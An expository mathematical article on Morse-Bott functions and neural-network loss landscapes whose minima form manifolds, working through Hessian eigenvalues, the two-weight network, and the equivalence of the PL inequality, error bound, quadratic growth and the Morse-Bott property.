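# Morse-Bott functions and loss landscapes whose minima form manifolds

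## Critical points, curvature and why minima need not be isolated

A Morse-Bott function is a smooth function whose critical points (the places where its slope is zero in every direction) form smooth curves, surfaces or higher-dimensional shapes, and which curves up or down in every direction that leaves them. Marston Morse developed the theory for isolated critical points in the 1920s, and Raoul Bott extended it to whole shapes of them in the 1950s. Training a neural network amounts to looking for a minimum of its error as a function of very many weights. In a large network, the minima usually form a continuum, so one can move from one best setting of the weights to another without the error rising. The shape of that continuum and the way the function curves around it affect how quickly training settles, which solution it reaches, and what anyone can learn by inspecting the finished weights.

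### Slope and curvature

A neural network computes its output from an input and a long list θ of d adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The list θ is a point in d-dimensional space. The loss L(θ) is a number that measures how badly the network with those parameters does on a fixed set of training examples. A common choice is the sum of the squared differences between the network's outputs and the right answers. The "loss landscape" is the graph of L over all θ.

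The gradient ∇L(θ) is the vector of the d first partial derivatives of L. It points in the direction of steepest ascent, and gradient descent, the basic training method, takes many small steps in the opposite direction. A point θ where the gradient is zero is a critical point, and gradient descent does not move from it. The set of all critical points is the critical set. *The Critical Points of a Function of n Variables* (Morse, 1931) gives this definition of a critical point in a footnote, and *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Cooper, 2020) uses the same one for network losses.

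The gradient alone cannot separate a valley floor from a mountain pass. For that one needs the Hessian H(θ), the d × d matrix of second partial derivatives. It is symmetric, so it has d real eigenvalues, with eigenvectors at right angles to one another. If p is a critical point and v is an eigenvector of length one with eigenvalue λ, then

L(p + tv) = L(p) + ½λt² + terms of order t³.

So a positive eigenvalue means that the loss rises like a parabola on both sides of p along v, and a negative one means that it falls. The number of negative eigenvalues is the index of the critical point. When no eigenvalue is zero, the second-derivative test classifies the point by its index. Index 0 is a local minimum, index d is a local maximum, and anything between is a saddle, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. In particular, a critical point whose eigenvalues are all positive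 is a strict local minimum, which means that the loss is lower there than at every other point nearby.

A critical point is degenerate when its Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, and Cooper speaks of "a rich zoo" of such points. A zero eigenvalue by itself doesn't determine whether the point is a minimum, or whether a minimum is isolated. For example, the functions x², x² + y⁴ and x² + y³ all have zero gradient at the origin and the same Hessian there, with eigenvalues 2 and 0. The first has a line of minima through the origin, the second has a strict minimum there, and the third has no minimum there because it is negative when x = 0 and y < 0.

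### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows the first of these behaviours has one input weight x and one output weight y. (Here x and y are the parameters, not the data.) It multiplies its input by x and the result by y. Ask it to return 1 when the input is 1, and half the squared error is

f(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)².

The gradient is (y(xy − 1), x(xy − 1)). It vanishes when xy = 1, and otherwise only when x and y are both zero. So the critical set consists of the origin and both branches of the hyperbola xy = 1.

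The loss is zero on the hyperbola, and since a square is never negative, every point on the hyperbola is a global minimum. Examples include the weights (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−10, −0.1).

The Hessian of f has diagonal entries y² and x², and both off-diagonal entries are 2xy − 1. At the origin the diagonal entries are 0 and the off-diagonal entries are −1, so the eigenvalues are 1 and −1. The origin is therefore a saddle of index 1, with loss ½. The loss decreases from the origin along the line y = x towards the two branches, and increases along y = −x.

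On the hyperbola the off-diagonal entries become 1. The determinant, which is the product of the eigenvalues, is x²y² − 1 = 0, and the trace, which is their sum, is x² + y². So the eigenvalues are 0 and x² + y². The landscape has two curved valleys with level floors, and the steepness of their walls varies from place to place. The curvature across the valley is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although the network computes the same function at both points. This difference matters a good deal when an optimiser moves around in the valley.

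### Manifolds, and the direction of no curvature

Smooth manifolds generalize smooth curves and surfaces to any dimension. A smooth manifold is a set that, near each of its points, becomes a piece of flat space of some fixed dimension after a smooth change of coordinates. The circle x² + y² = 1 in the plane is a manifold of dimension 1 because any short enough arc can be straightened into a piece of a line. Two crossing lines are not a manifold because four arms meet at the crossing, and no smooth change of coordinates turns them into one line.

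At the point (cos a, sin a) of the circle, the tangent direction is (−sin a, cos a), which runs along the circle, and the normal direction is (cos a, sin a), which points straight out of it. There is one normal direction, so the circle has codimension 1. In three-dimensional space, the same circle still has dimension 1, but it has two independent normal directions at each point, so its codimension is 2. In general, the codimension k is the number of parameters minus the dimension of the manifold.

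The hyperbola is also a one-dimensional manifold (in two pieces), and since all its points are minima with the same loss, it is a minimum manifold. At the point (x, y), its tangent direction is (x, −y) and its normal direction is (y, x). Both are eigenvectors of the Hessian, the tangent with eigenvalue zero and the normal with eigenvalue x² + y². The loss therefore has zero curvature along the hyperbola and positive curvature perpendicular to it.

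That is no accident of the example. Suppose γ(t) is any smooth curve made of critical points, with velocity γ′(t) that is never zero. Then

∇L(γ(t)) = 0 for every t, and differentiating in t gives
H(γ(t)) γ′(t) = 0.

By the second line, the velocity is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. Feehan (2020) states more generally that when the critical set is a manifold, its tangent space at each point lies inside the kernel of the Hessian, the set of directions that the Hessian sends to zero. The Hessian therefore has at least m zero eigenvalues at each point of an m-dimensional manifold of minima.

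The textbook test for a strict minimum requires every eigenvalue of the Hessian to be positive. It cannot apply anywhere on a minimum manifold of dimension one or more, because at least one eigenvalue is zero there. The points on such a manifold are not strict minima, since each has neighbours with the same loss. A zero eigenvalue at the end of training is therefore not a sign that training stopped too early.

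The converse is false. The critical set of y⁴ on the plane is the x-axis, which accounts for one zero eigenvalue of the Hessian, but on that axis the Hessian is zero in both directions. The loss still rises away from the axis, but near the axis it rises much more slowly than a parabola. Bott's condition excludes exactly this extra flatness.

### Morse's points and Bott's manifolds

A Morse function is a function whose Hessian is invertible, meaning it has no zero eigenvalues, at every critical point. Its critical points are isolated. Near a critical point p with Hessian H, the gradient at p + v is approximately Hv. Because H has no zero eigenvalues, the length of Hv is at least a fixed positive multiple of the length of v. For small nonzero v, the approximation error is smaller in length than Hv, so the gradient is nonzero and there are no other critical points close to p.

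Bott (1982) recounts the Morse lemma in *Lectures on Morse Theory, Old and New*. Around a nondegenerate critical point, one can choose coordinates in which the function exactly equals its value at the point, minus the squares of some coordinates, plus the squares of the rest. The number of minus signs is the index. All nondegenerate critical points of the same index therefore look alike up to a smooth change of coordinates.

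Morse wanted to count critical points. A biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes the elementary theory as relating the number of critical points of each index to the Betti numbers of the underlying space, which count its connected pieces, independent loops, enclosed cavities and their higher-dimensional analogues. The Morse inequalities state that, for a Morse function on a closed, bounded space, the number of critical points of index k is at least the k-th Betti number. *Morse theory indomitable* (Bott, 1988) uses the standard example, which is height on a torus that stands upright like a wheel. Its four critical points are the bottom of the torus, the saddles at the bottom and top of the hole, and the top of the torus, with indices 0, 1, 1 and 2. There are therefore 1, 2 and 1 critical points of index 0, 1 and 2, which equal the Betti numbers of the torus.

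Counting critical points in this way requires that there be finitely many of them. Whyburn (1929), in *Non-isolated critical points of functions*, remarked that Morse had imposed conditions sufficient to guarantee at most a finite number in the region under study. This restriction is milder than it seems, because nondegenerate functions are generic. Bott notes that every smooth function can be approximated by one whose critical points are all nondegenerate.

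The two-weight network illustrates this. Adding a small penalty on large weights, ½ε(x² + y²) with ε between 0 and 1 (known as weight decay), removes the hyperbola of minima and leaves only three critical points, the saddle at the origin and two minima at (a, a) and (−a, −a), where a² = 1 − ε. The Hessian at either minimum has eigenvalues 2 − 2ε and 2ε, both positive, so the penalised loss is a Morse function. But when ε is 0.001, one curvature is about a thousand times the other. For most purposes the landscape is still a curved valley, now with a very slight slope along its floor, and describing it that way is more informative than calling it a Morse function.

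Morse's 1931 paper also treats very general critical sets. Morse assigned "type numbers" to any closed set of critical points that share one value and lie a positive distance from the rest. These numbers specify how many ideal critical points of each index the set counts as. Bott later judged that evaluating them "becomes quite difficult" for arbitrary critical sets, but that the old computation carries over almost unchanged under one extension of nondegeneracy. In this extension, the critical set is a manifold and the Hessian is nondegenerate in the normal directions.

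Lay the torus flat, like a doughnut on a plate, and the difference is easy to see. Height now has a circle of minima at the bottom, a circle of maxima at the top and no isolated critical points whatever. Bott counts each circle as one point of the circle's own index plus one point of the next index up, because a circle has one connected piece and one loop. The bottom circle has index 0 and contributes indices 0 and 1. The top circle has index 1, since on the surface only one direction leads off it, downhill, and it contributes 1 and 2. The total is again one, two, one. (Tilt the doughnut slightly and each circle breaks up into two isolated points with just those indices.)

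The definition first appeared in Bott's *Nondegenerate Critical Manifolds* (1954), and Feehan traces it to the paper's opening page. Bott's own recollections of its purpose differ a little in emphasis, but the 1982 lectures name the problem of closed geodesics as the first motive. A closed geodesic is a loop on a curved surface that lies as a taut string would, such as a great circle on a sphere. To find these loops, one can approximate them by polygons with many vertices and add up the squared lengths of the sides. Closed geodesics are then critical points of this sum, called the energy. Shifting all the vertices along such a loop by the same amount changes the list of vertices, which is the variable, but leaves the loop and its energy the same. Every closed geodesic therefore comes with a full circle of critical points, and a second circle for the loop run backwards. No perturbation of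 the surface removes these circles, so the critical points cannot be isolated, and Bott wrote that the best one can hope for is nondegeneracy in the extended sense.

The 1988 lecture emphasizes topology. Bott recalls having seen by 1950 how to count higher-dimensional critical sets, and says the main insight was that what Morse had done for spheres would also work for compact Lie groups, which are smooth spaces of symmetries such as the rotations. With Samelson, Bott then extended the approach to the wider class of symmetric spaces. Continuous families of critical points were useful in this work. Bott deliberately looked for pairs of points joined by as large a family of shortest paths as possible, just as a whole circle of meridians joins the two poles of a globe, and used the shape of that family to determine the topology of the larger space. This led to the periodicity theorem, which describes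 a repeating pattern in the topology of the classical groups of matrices and is probably Bott's best-known result.

Michael Atiyah wrote in a memoir of Bott that critical points are isolated in the generic case, but Bott realised that things "in nature" are not generic and that critical points often come along submanifolds. The two-weight network and the closed geodesic are both examples. Multiplying x by any nonzero number c and dividing y by c leaves the product xy unchanged, and therefore also the network's output on every input and the loss. Similarly, the vertices of a closed geodesic can slide round their loop at constant energy. A small random perturbation of f would destroy the hyperbola, but the loss function is not chosen at random. It comes from the network's architecture, which allows this rescaling.

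## The Morse-Bott property and three inequalities equivalent to it

Rescaling explains why the two-weight network has a curve of minima, but not how steeply the loss rises away from that curve. Bott's condition is about the second matter. Take a function f of d variables with two continuous derivatives, and let p be one of its critical points. Then f is Morse-Bott at p when both of these hold:

1. Near p, the critical set is a smooth manifold C.
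2. The kernel of the Hessian at p is exactly the tangent space of C at p.

The kernel of the Hessian always contains the tangent space, so the second part only requires that it contain nothing else. One can check this by counting nonzero eigenvalues. If C has codimension k, the Hessian at p has at most k nonzero eigenvalues, and f is Morse-Bott at p when the Hessian has exactly k. An isolated critical point is a manifold of dimension 0 and codimension d, so the condition there reduces to Morse's condition that the Hessian be invertible.

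If f is Morse-Bott at p, it is also Morse-Bott at all critical points close to p. The eigenvalues of the Hessian vary continuously, so the k that are nonzero at p stay nonzero at these points, and there cannot be more than k nonzero eigenvalues. The index is also constant along a connected critical manifold on which f is Morse-Bott, because an eigenvalue would have to pass through zero to change sign, and none of these k eigenvalues can be zero.

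### The Morse-Bott lemma

The Morse lemma carries over almost word for word. Around a point where f is Morse-Bott, one can choose smooth coordinates in three groups u, v and w so that

f = c − |v|² + |w|²,

where c is the value of f on C. Berghoff (2009), in *S¹-Equivariant Morse Cohomology*, gives the lemma in this form. The number of v coordinates is the index. The u coordinates, d − k of them, run along C and do not appear in the formula at all. At a minimum there are no v coordinates either, and the graph of f = c + |w|² is a straight trough with a level floor.

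Such coordinates can straighten the curved valley of the two-weight loss f(x, y) = ½(xy − 1)². Around the branch of the hyperbola xy = 1 with x > 0, let u = x and w = (xy − 1)/√2. Then f = w² exactly, so in these coordinates the valley is straight and its walls have the same curvature everywhere.

The lemma describes the kind of shape but not the steepness. Rebjock and Boumal (2024), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, record the steepness separately with a number μ > 0. They call f μ-Morse-Bott at a minimum when every Hessian eigenvalue in the normal directions is at least μ. On the hyperbola the normal eigenvalue is x² + y², which is at least 2xy = 2, so the two-weight loss is 2-Morse-Bott at every minimum.

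### At the minima, or everywhere

Authors differ about where the property has to hold. Berghoff's definition covers the whole critical set, which must be a finite disjoint union of connected manifolds with a nondegenerate Hessian in the normal directions of each. Arbel and Mairal (2022), in *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, study nested optimisation problems whose inner problem may have a continuum of solutions, and they also require the property at every critical point, including saddles and maxima. Rebjock and Boumal require it only at a given local minimum p, and they consider only the set S of local minima with the same value as p. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) uses a still narrower definition, which covers only the connected component of the global minima that the training trajectory visits.

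These local versions cannot overlook other critical points close by. If M is a manifold of critical points and the Hessian is nondegenerate in the directions normal to M, then M contains all the critical points in some neighbourhood of M. The argument that isolates the critical points of a Morse function also proves this, with each displacement measured from the nearest point of M so that it is normal to M.

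A loss that is Morse-Bott at its minima can still fail to be Morse-Bott at other critical points. The two-weight loss is Morse-Bott everywhere, since its only other critical point, the saddle at the origin, has an invertible Hessian. Adding a third weight to the chain gives the loss ½(xyz − 1)². Its minima form the surface xyz = 1, and the loss is Morse-Bott there because the gradient of xyz is nonzero and gives the one normal direction, along which the curvature is positive. The remaining critical points are those where at least two of the three weights are zero, which form the three coordinate axes. At (a, 0, 0) with a ≠ 0, the Hessian has eigenvalues 0, a and −a, so the loss is Morse-Bott there too. It fails to be Morse-Bott only at the origin, where the three axes meet and the Hessian is zero. We can ignore that saddle when analyzing the last stretch of training, but an analysis of how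 training gets from an arbitrary start to the minima has to account for it or explain why the trajectory avoids it.

### Testing the definition

Four functions of two variables show the ways in which a nonnegative function can pass or fail.

For y², the critical set is the x-axis. The Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and 2, and its kernel is the x-direction, which is tangent to the axis, so the function is Morse-Bott at every critical point.

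The function y⁴ has the same smooth critical set, but its Hessian is zero there, so it fails only the second part of the definition, at every point of the axis.

For x²y², the critical set is the union of the two axes. At (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, the curvature across the x-axis is 2a², so the function satisfies the Morse-Bott condition everywhere on the critical set except the origin, where the set isn't a manifold. The curvature 2a² shrinks to zero as the point approaches the origin.

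The function (y² − x³)² vanishes on the curve of points (t², t³), which approaches the origin tangent to the positive x-axis and turns straight back, forming a cusp. A cusp is a subtler failure than a cross because the curve has no branch point, yet no smooth change of coordinates in the plane turns it into a line. Away from the cusp, the normal curvature is 8t⁶ + 18t⁸, which is positive, so the function is Morse-Bott there, but the curvature again goes to zero as t does.

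Powers on the line make the simplest check of all. For each n ≥ 2 the only critical point of xⁿ is the origin, which is a perfectly good manifold of dimension 0. The second derivative there is 2 when n = 2 and zero for every larger n, so only x² is Morse-Bott. The wording in Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, leads to the same verdict, since it demands a Hessian that is nondegenerate along the normal bundle of a manifold of critical points. (Their two-layer networks turn out to have some families of minima that satisfy this at almost every point and others that satisfy it nowhere.)

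### Three inequalities

To apply the definition one must already know that the minima form a manifold, and know which directions are tangent to it. For a large model that is a lot to ask. People who study the convergence of algorithms have mostly preferred to assume an inequality. Write f_S for the common value of f on S, and dist(x, S) for the distance from x to the nearest point of S. Each of the following has to hold for all x in some neighbourhood of the minimum p, with some μ > 0:

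- The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality: |∇f(x)|² ≥ 2μ (f(x) − f_S).
- The error bound: |∇f(x)| ≥ μ dist(x, S).
- Quadratic growth: f(x) − f_S ≥ ½μ dist(x, S)².

Rebjock and Boumal trace the first to work by Polyak and by Łojasiewicz in the 1960s, the second to a 1993 paper by Luo and Tseng, and the third back at least to Bonnans and Ioffe in 1995. The factors of 2 come from the function ½μy², which satisfies all three with equality. Each inequality requires f to be at least as steep as this trough. The first compares slope with height, the second slope with distance, and the third height with distance.

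The PL inequality is the most convenient in practice because S does not appear in it. If the lowest possible loss is known (zero, for a network that can fit its data exactly), one can evaluate both sides at any point without having located a minimum. The inequality also implies that wherever the gradient vanishes near p, the excess f(x) − f_S vanishes too, so there are no saddles or higher local minima near p. The error bound also excludes such points, but quadratic growth does not do so directly.

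For the two-weight loss the calculation takes one line. The squared length of the gradient is (x² + y²)(xy − 1)², and therefore

|∇f|² = 2(x² + y²) f.

Here x² + y² takes the place of μ, and on the hyperbola it equals the normal curvature. It is 2 at the minimum (1, 1) but 1.62 at (0.9, 0.9). So the PL inequality holds near (1, 1) with any μ below 2, in a neighbourhood that must shrink as μ approaches 2, but it doesn't hold with μ = 2 in any neighbourhood of that point. No single positive μ works over the whole plane, because x² + y² falls to zero at the saddle.

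For y⁴, the ratio of |∇f|² to f is 16y², which goes to zero at the axis, so no μ works. The other two inequalities also fail, because for small y, y⁴ is smaller than any positive multiple of y², and the slope 4|y|³ is smaller than any positive multiple of |y|. For x²y², the inequalities fail near the point where the axes cross. On the diagonal x = y = t, the height is t⁴, the distance to the nearer axis is t, and the slope is 2√2 t³ for small positive t.

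In all these examples, the three inequalities hold exactly where the function is Morse-Bott. Rebjock and Boumal proved that if f has two continuous derivatives near the local minimum p, then the PL inequality, the error bound, quadratic growth and the Morse-Bott property are equivalent there, though passing from one to another may require a smaller neighbourhood and an arbitrarily small decrease in μ.

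It is surprising that the inequalities imply the Morse-Bott property, because none of them explicitly requires the set S to be smooth. Rebjock and Boumal prove that if a twice-differentiable function satisfies the PL inequality, then S is a manifold. This removes a reasonable objection, which they note themselves, that the Morse-Bott property assumes too much by requiring S to be a manifold from the start.

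Several of the implications were already known. According to Rebjock and Boumal, the main missing ones were that PL implies Morse-Bott and that quadratic growth implies the error bound.

| From (with constant μ) | To | Constant obtained | Continuous derivatives needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL | Quadratic growth | μ | one |
| PL | Error bound | μ | one |
| Error bound | Quadratic growth | μ | one |
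| PL | Morse-Bott | μ | two |
| Morse-Bott | Quadratic growth | any number below μ | two |
| Quadratic growth | Error bound | any number below μ | two |
| Error bound | PL | any number below μ | two |

The Morse-Bott constant bounds the curvature only at the point p, whereas the inequalities must hold throughout a neighbourhood, where the curvature may be slightly lower, as at (0.9, 0.9). Their constant may therefore be slightly smaller. In the other direction, shrinking the neighbourhood to p recovers the full constant, so an error bound or quadratic growth with constant μ also implies normal eigenvalues of at least μ.

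These results are local. *Smooth globally PLI functions are nonlinear least-squares, and so are their gradient-dominated cousins* (2026) notes that a minimum with an invertible Hessian yields a PL inequality on a neighbourhood, but that this neighbourhood need not contain every point whose loss is below some threshold, because the loss may be nearly as low at points far away. A small loss therefore does not guarantee that the inequality applies. *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C² functions* (2026) calls requiring the PL inequality at every point "in some sense, a rather strong assumption". *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock, 2026) shows how severely this requirement restricts a smooth function.

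### Why the inequalities force a manifold

One can prove the equivalence by showing that Morse-Bott implies quadratic growth, quadratic growth implies the error bound, the error bound implies PL, and, in the only hard step, PL implies Morse-Bott.

Take a point x near p, let y be the nearest point of S, and put v = x − y. Since f has two continuous derivatives and its gradient vanishes at y,

f(x) − f_S = ½ v·H(y)v + terms small compared with |v|²,
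∇f(x) = H(y)v + terms small compared with |v|.

If f is Morse-Bott, then v is normal to S and v·H(y)v is at least about μ|v|². The first line then gives quadratic growth.

Quadratic growth implies the error bound even if S is not assumed to be a manifold. In this setting, a direction at y is called normal if it makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with every direction in which S extends from y. A point reached by moving a small distance t from y in a normal direction is at distance t from S, up to smaller terms. Quadratic growth says that f must rise by at least ½μt² over that distance, so by Taylor expansion the curvature in that direction is at least μ. The vector v from y to x is normal in this sense, so H(y)v has length at least μ|v|, and the second line gives the error bound.

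The PL inequality follows from the error bound by one more substitution. Up to smaller terms, the excess f(x) − f_S is half the inner product of v and the gradient, so it is at most ½|v||∇f(x)|. The error bound gives |v| ≤ |∇f(x)|/μ, so the excess is at most |∇f(x)|²/(2μ), which is the PL inequality. Because of the neglected terms, each of these steps makes the constant μ slightly smaller.

The remaining claim is that PL makes S a manifold, which Rebjock and Boumal introduce with the cross. Suppose the minima near p formed two perpendicular lines that meet at p. The gradient is zero along both lines, so the Hessian at p sends both directions to zero and, in the plane, must be the zero matrix. But PL implies quadratic growth, so at every other point of the cross the curvature perpendicular to the line is at least μ. The eigenvalues of a continuous Hessian cannot jump from μ to zero, so the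 minima cannot form a cross. The proof for sets of arbitrary shape has four steps.

First, the positive eigenvalues of the Hessian at any minimum near p are all at least μ. Let λ > 0 be an eigenvalue at p. At a distance t from p along its eigenvector, the excess loss is about ½λt² and the gradient has length about λt. The PL inequality then becomes λ²t² ≥ 2μ · ½λt², up to smaller terms, which simplifies to λ ≥ μ. The same argument applies at every other point of S close to p.

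Second, the rank of the Hessian is the same at all points of S near p. Suppose k eigenvalues are positive at p. By continuity, those k stay positive at nearby points of S, and the other d − k stay below μ. But every eigenvalue at a point of S is either zero or at least μ, so the other d − k are zero.

Third, the gradient near S lies almost entirely in the steep directions. At a point x near S, the gradient is approximately H(y)v, which lies in the span of the k eigenvectors of H(y) with positive eigenvalue. So the part of ∇f(x) outside the span of the top k eigenvectors is small compared with |v| and, by the error bound, also small compared with the gradient.

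Fourth comes the implicit function theorem, which says that k smooth equations in d unknowns define a manifold of codimension k wherever the gradients of the k equations are linearly independent. Let e₁, …, e_k be the eigenvectors at p with positive eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_k, and let Z be the set of points near p where

e₁·∇f(x) = 0, …, e_k·∇f(x) = 0.

At p the gradient of the i-th equation is H(p)eᵢ = λᵢeᵢ. These k vectors are nonzero and perpendicular to one another, so Z is a manifold of codimension k near p. It contains S near p, because the whole gradient vanishes on S. Conversely, at a point of Z near p the k steep components of the gradient are zero. By the third step, the remaining components together have at most, say, half the length of the whole gradient. Since they now make up the whole gradient, it must be zero. So each point of Z near p is a critical point and by PL belongs to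 S, which means that S and Z coincide near p.

S is now a manifold of codimension k and the Hessian has rank k on it, so comparing dimensions shows that the Hessian's kernel is the tangent space of S. The first step gives the eigenvalue bound μ. If f has r ≥ 2 continuous derivatives, the functions in the equations that define Z have r − 1, so the argument also shows that S is a C^(r−1) manifold.

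Without PL, the third step can fail. For x² + y⁴ at the origin, k = 1 and the only steep direction is x, so Z is the set where 2x = 0, which is the y-axis. Z is a manifold, but the only minimum is the origin. At every other point of Z, the gradient (0, 4y³) is nonzero and points along the flat direction, so the point is not critical. For the two-weight loss at (1, 1), the steep direction is the diagonal, and Z is the set where (xy − 1)(x + y) = 0. Near (1, 1), x + y is not zero, so Z is exactly the hyperbola xy = 1.

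### What goes wrong with one derivative

The second derivative is doing real work in this proof, and Rebjock and Boumal give examples to show that one can't drop it. The function

f(x, y) = x²y²/(x² + y²), with f = 0 at the origin,

has one continuous derivative, and its minima form a cross. In polar coordinates it equals ¼r² sin²(2φ), where φ is the angle from the x-axis, and the ratio of |∇f|² to f is 4 − 3 sin²(2φ). That is never less than 1, so f satisfies the PL inequality with μ = ½, crossing included.

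The theorem does not apply to this function because its second derivative is discontinuous at the origin. The valley walls of x²y² flatten out towards the origin, but dividing by x² + y² keeps them steep, with a curvature of 2 at every point of either axis except the origin. This curvature is in the y-direction on the x-axis and in the x-direction on the y-axis. A continuous Hessian would have to match both at the origin, which is impossible. So if the minima form a cross, either the walls flatten out towards the crossing or the second derivative is discontinuous there.

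This function also shows that the constants worsen when f has only one derivative. It satisfies the error bound with constant 1/√2, about 0.71, but the PL inequality only with constant ½. For functions whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L, the guaranteed PL constant is μ²/L. Rebjock and Boumal credit this result to Karimi and colleagues (2016).

A second example breaks the link between quadratic growth and PL. Let

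f(x) = 2x² + x² sin(1/√|x|), with f(0) = 0.

The sine is never below −1, so f(x) ≥ x² and f has quadratic growth around its minimum at zero. For small positive x, the derivative contains the term −½√x cos(1/√x), which is far larger than the remaining terms, of order x, and changes sign infinitely often as x approaches zero. So f has local minima arbitrarily close to zero. At each of them the gradient is zero but f is positive, so both PL and the error bound fail. If f had a continuous second derivative, such local minima could not accumulate at a point of quadratic growth.

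The last example is the function f that gives half the squared distance to a filled square in the plane. Outside the square, the gradient at x is the vector from the nearest point of the square to x, so its squared length is twice f(x), and PL holds with μ = 1. The set of minima is the filled square, including its edges and corners.

Whether the theorem applies to a neural network therefore depends in part on the activation function. With a smooth activation such as the hyperbolic tangent, the squared-error loss is infinitely differentiable and the four conditions are equivalent. Rectified linear units have a kink at zero, so the loss may not be differentiable at some weights, and a PL inequality observed near such points would not show that the minima form a manifold.

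### The Łojasiewicz exponent

When the condition fails, one would like to know by how much. A family of weaker inequalities provides a scale. An analytic function is one that equals its Taylor series near each point. For any analytic function f and any critical point p, Łojasiewicz proved that there are a constant C > 0 and an exponent α below 1 such that

|∇f(x)| ≥ C |f(x) − f(p)|^α for all x near p.

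Near p, the difference f(x) − f(p) is less than 1, so a smaller α gives a stronger inequality. The best exponent is therefore the smallest one that works, which Feehan places in [½, 1). When p is a minimum, the inequality with α = ½ is the PL inequality with 2μ = C².

Feehan and Haraux found that a monomial of total degree N ≥ 2 has exponent 1 − 1/N. So y² has exponent ½, and both y⁴ and x²y² have exponent ¾. The exponent measures how slowly the function steepens, whichever part of the Morse-Bott definition fails. It therefore doesn't distinguish y⁴, whose minima form a smooth line but are too flat, from x²y², whose minima form a cross.

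By the resolution of singularities theorem, a change of variables that is invertible away from the level set through p turns any analytic function minus its value at p into a single monomial, up to sign. Feehan uses this to prove Łojasiewicz's inequality. The lowest possible degree is N = 2, and the monomial is then ±y₁² or y₁y₂, both of which are Morse-Bott. This suggests that an exponent of ½ should force the original function to be Morse-Bott too. Feehan proved this using a version of the Morse lemma for degenerate critical points instead, because deducing it from the monomial appears to be difficult.

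Feehan's theorem and the later one by Rebjock and Boumal overlap, but neither implies the other. Feehan's requires an analytic function but covers every critical point, including saddles and maxima, and extends to suitable functions on infinite-dimensional spaces. Rebjock and Boumal's requires only two continuous derivatives but applies only at local minima. Both kinds of generality are useful for networks. With analytic activations, Feehan's theorem implies that a saddle of the loss with exponent ½ also lies on a smooth manifold of critical points, and that the kernel of the Hessian there contains only directions tangent to the manifold.

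Rebjock and Boumal observed that the possible exponents near a minimum have a gap just above ½. If the Hessian changes at a bounded rate, any exponent from ½ up to but not including ⅔ implies PL, and with three continuous derivatives so does ⅔ itself. An exponent α forces f to grow at least like the distance to S raised to the power 1/(1 − α), and this power is less than 3 when α is below ⅔. In a normal direction with zero curvature, f would rise by at most a multiple of t³ at distance t from S, which is too slow, so no such direction can exist.

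Amdeberhan and Hà (2026), in *Optimal Łojasiewicz–Simon Exponents and the Intrinsic Singularities of Analytic Functionals*, found the corresponding gap for analytic functions at critical points of any type, and with it a practical test for the Morse-Bott property. The test uses the classical Lyapunov–Schmidt reduction, which removes the directions in which the Hessian is invertible. Let K be the kernel of the Hessian at p. Each small displacement ξ in K has exactly one small correction in the remaining directions that makes the gradient's components in those directions vanish. The "reduced energy" Γ(ξ) is the value of f at the corrected point, minus f(p). It is a function on K alone, and its Taylor series has no terms below third order.

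Amdeberhan and Hà proved that f is Morse-Bott at p exactly when Γ is zero throughout a neighbourhood, and that f and Γ have the same best exponent. If Γ is not identically zero, let m ≥ 3 be the degree of its first nonzero term. Then the best exponent is at least 1 − 1/m, which is at least ⅔, so no best exponent lies strictly between ½ and ⅔. At a local minimum, m must be even, since Γ would otherwise take negative values, so m is at least 4 and the exponent is at least ¾.

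The functions (x − y²)² and (x − y²)² + y⁴ show why one has to make the correction before looking at the higher terms. They have the same Hessian at the origin, and K is the y-direction for both. Expanding the square gives each a y⁴ term, but this does not rule out the Morse-Bott property. The correction sets x = y². The first function then has Γ = 0, so it is Morse-Bott, and its minima form a parabola. The second has Γ = y⁴, an isolated minimum and exponent ¾.

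The exponent can be larger than the lower bound 1 − 1/m. Amdeberhan and Hà give the example x³ + y¹⁰⁰, whose first nonzero term has degree 3 but whose exponent is 99/100, because the function is far flatter along the y-axis than the cubic term suggests. They consider the analytic curves that approach the point and on which Γ is not identically zero. For each curve, they divide the order to which the gradient of Γ vanishes by the order to which Γ vanishes, and they show that the exponent is the largest of these ratios. This maximum is always attained and is rational. For the cusp function (y² − x³)², the Hessian at the tip is zero, so Γ is the function itself. Along the y-axis it equals y⁴, and the ratio is ¾. Along the x-axis it equals x⁶ and its gradient has length 6|x|⁵, so the ratio is 5/6, which is the maximum. The cusp therefore has a larger exponent than the cross, although both functions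 begin with a term of degree four. An exponent of ½ lets gradient descent converge to a minimum exponentially fast, and larger exponents generally do not.

Amdeberhan and Hà also computed the exponent for a family of functions where it depends on the rank of a matrix. Let Q be the sum of the squares of a matrix's r × r minors, which are the determinants of its r × r submatrices. Q is zero exactly when the matrix has rank below r. At a matrix of rank s < r, the exponent is 1 − 1/(2(r − s)). For a 2 × 2 matrix and r = 2, Q is the squared determinant. Its exponent is ½ at every matrix of rank one, where the set of singular matrices is a smooth manifold of dimension three. The exponent is ¾ at the zero matrix, where that set comes to a point like the tip of a cone.

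## Losses whose critical sets are spheres, tori and products

Suppose a model's only output is the squared length of its weight vector x, and the target for that output is a positive number y. Up to a constant factor, the squared error is

f(x) = ¼(|x|² − y)².

Differentiating once and then again gives

∇f(x) = (|x|² − y) x,
H(x) = (|x|² − y) I + 2xxᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and xxᵀ is the matrix that sends a vector v to (x·v)x. The gradient vanishes at the origin and on the sphere of radius √y, and nowhere else.

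On the sphere the first term of the Hessian is zero. The second term multiplies x by 2|x|² = 2y and sends every vector perpendicular to x to zero. If x has n entries, the Hessian therefore has one positive eigenvalue, 2y, in the radial direction, and its kernel is exactly the (n − 1)-dimensional tangent space of the sphere. At the origin the Hessian is −yI, so f has a nondegenerate maximum of index n there, with loss y²/4. So f is Morse-Bott at every critical point. With two weights its graph looks like a sombrero, with a round hump inside a circular trough. With one weight the sphere is the pair of points ±√y, and the hump separates two wells.

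Since |∇f|² = 4|x|² f, the PL inequality holds near the sphere for any μ below the normal curvature, 2y.

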